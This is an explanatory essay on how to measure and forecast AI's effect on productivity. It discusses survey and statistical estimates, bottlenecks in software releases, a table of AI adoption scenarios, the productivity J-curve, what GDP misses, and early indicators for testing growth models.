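US productivity has grown faster recently. Brynjolfsson estimated early in 2026 that it had risen by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and he attributed part of the increase to AI. In 2025, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming had tried to measure AI's contribution by asking workers how much time generative AI saved them. The reported savings came to 1.6 percent of all working hours, which they calculated could have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT came out. Productivity growth had also sped up more since the pandemic in industries where workers reported larger savings.

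That estimate is at least three times the gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent that Acemoglu's formula gives with Korinek and colleagues' inputs for 2026. The two measure slightly different things (labour productivity and TFP), but most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much AI is used and how large a saving it brings. Workers may overestimate the time they save, and some probably use it for something other than more work.

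One year of high productivity growth is weak evidence that the average has risen. Suppose annual growth varies around its average by about 1.2 points, and an economist wants to be fairly sure of a rise (two standard errors). A rise of 0.6 points, roughly the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's, would take 16 years to detect. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points would take about three years, and a rise of five points would take one. Economists can therefore use national productivity data to reject the highest forecasts soon, but they will need much longer to choose between the low ones.

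Errors in the data make this harder. Official British figures showed productivity falling by 0.5 percent in the year to mid-2025. Christensen and Thwaites replaced the official employment survey, which had a small and biased sample, with estimates based mainly on tax records. These showed fewer hours worked for the same output, so measured productivity rose by 1.6 percent instead. The 2.1-point difference is larger than most estimates of what AI will add to productivity in a year. Christensen and Thwaites advise against putting much weight on any single year, and they supported a lower long-run forecast even though their own latest figure was good.

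The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) forecasts GDP growth of 3.0 percent a year over 11 years. According to Econbrowser's *What Drives the Administration's Trend GDP Forecast?* (2026), this relies on labour productivity growing by 2.9 percent a year, and it puts GDP above even the most optimistic forecast in a Wall Street Journal survey. CBO (2026) expects growth of only 1.8 percent a year in 2027 and 2028, even after allowing for generative AI. After 11 years the economy would be 38 percent larger on the White House's path and about 23 percent larger on CBO's estimate of sustainable output. For the first five years, however, the gap between the two paths is about the size of CBO's usual error, so a recession or an investment boom could easily hide which forecast had the better account of productivity.

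### Evidence on bottlenecks from software

Studies of a single industry can isolate AI's effect better than national figures can. Software is a good industry to study because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

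The bottleneck argument predicts this. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and get it to users, and faster coding does not speed up those steps by itself. The downloads suggest a further limit, since people may not want much more software than they already have.

But this finding isn't enough to determine how strong the bottleneck is. Suppose a release needs both coding and other work, and only coding has increased, to 2.8 times its previous level. Releases would rise by 30 percent if the elasticity of substitution between the two were 0.5 and coding made up 36 percent of the original cost, or if the elasticity were 2 and coding made up 21 percent. Further increases in coding could never raise releases by more than 56 percent above their original level in the first case, but could raise them without limit in the second.

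To tell these cases apart, researchers need either a good estimate of coding's share of the cost or a larger change in coding. If coding rose to ten times its old level and the other work stayed the same, releases would be 48 percent higher in the first case and 110 percent higher in the second. But firms will not keep the other work the same. They can move programmers into testing and design or use AI there too, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how fast they will do so. A gap measured soon after a new tool arrives probably makes the bottleneck look tighter than it will be later.

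### Why slow growth fits both a modest and a steep path

So far, AI has had little visible effect on the economy as a whole. Korinek and colleagues say this could mean either that the effects will stay small or that a much larger change is just beginning. They conclude that nobody can yet rule out any of their three scenarios, and that the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

The reason is partly that all three scenarios start from the same measurements of AI's reach and use in mid-2026. Reach and use then follow S-shaped curves, which look alike near the bottom. Their equations imply these shares of all work in the economy done with AI:

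| Start of | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

Multiplying these shares by the savings on each task and the labour share gives a TFP gain, relative to the path without AI, of 0.3 percent in the modest scenario and 0.8 percent in the extreme one at the start of 2027. This difference of half a percentage point is too small to detect in national statistics. A year later the gains are 0.4 and 2.7 percent, and the difference should begin to show.

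The scenarios share an uncertain starting point. In late 2025, the 18 percent of US firms that used AI employed 32 percent of workers. But these firms used AI for only some of their work, so Korinek and colleagues assume people use it in 10 percent of the cases where it could help. If the true figure were 20 percent, AI would already be doing more work than it does at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario.

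Even firms that adopt AI quickly may not become more productive at once. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 workers takes ten of them off their normal jobs for a year to reorganise its work around AI. It sells 10 percent less, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although it has built something valuable that the statistics don't count. When the reorganisation starts to raise output, measured productivity rises by more than it should, because the statistics left out the investment behind it. Weak productivity growth during heavy adoption is therefore compatible both with a later boom and with firms wasting their money, and the two look the same during the dip.

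### What GDP misses

Statisticians have undercounted a technology boom before. Until 1999, US national accounts treated software bought by businesses as an input used up in production, like electricity, and so left it out of GDP. That year, statisticians began counting it as investment and also changed how they measured some prices. Largely because of these changes, CBO says, estimated annual GDP growth for 1992 to 1998 rose by 0.4 percentage points. The original figures had therefore left out some of the effect of computers, and similar revisions could follow for AI.

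GDP also leaves out most of what people gain from free or cheap services. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI was worth $97 billion to US consumers in 2024 beyond what they paid for it. That is about 0.3 percent of GDP, which is enough to matter when comparing forecasts of 0.07 and 0.7 percentage points a year. But it is far too small to hide growth of 15 or 30 percent, which would show up in construction, electricity use and trade even if the national accounts were badly wrong.

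### Where the models disagree soonest

GDP responds late and economists measure it imperfectly, so the models' inputs are better early tests than the growth rates they predict. The table lists some inputs on which the predictions of slow and fast accounts of AI already differ.

| What to measure | Slow growth or strong bottlenecks | Fast growth or weak bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| Rise during 2027 in the share of work done with AI | 36% (modest scenario) | 190% (extreme scenario) |
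| Share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | 1.7% (the average since 1950) | about 25% (leaves people 1% of tasks in ten years) |
| Software releases, if coding rises tenfold and other work stays the same | +48% | +110% |
| Spending on a task, relative to others, after AI cuts its cost to a quarter | halves | quadruples |

The first row is probably the most useful. Researchers disagree about the level of AI use because they define it differently, but they can agree on its growth if they measure it the same way each year. In the substantial scenario, the share rises by 95 percent during 2027, so even a rough survey should be enough to distinguish the three scenarios. The second row is weaker because the only long series comes from ChatGPT's judgements about past automation.

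The last two rows concern the elasticity of substitution across tasks, which cannot be inferred from growth in AI use, however fast. Testing the high forecasts therefore needs evidence on both speed and bottlenecks.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest watching AI's abilities directly as well. Planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, or does more than half of AI research. These signs would come earlier than any in the table, but they would support the forecasts of what AI can do, not the equations that predict growth from those abilities.

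Those equations are the least tested part. Sarma and colleagues find that too few forecasts have resolved to judge how well calibrated the field's forecasters are, and that nobody has independently validated its influential models. Nobody has checked the parameters of any model that links AI's abilities to economic change, including GATE, against outcomes. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions stress-test the models and compare their predictions with events as evidence accumulates.

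For that to work, modellers have to publish predictions for quantities like those in the table before the data arrive, and say what result would make them change a parameter. The first figures for 2027 will come out in 2028, two years before the scenarios end, although statisticians will revise them for years.
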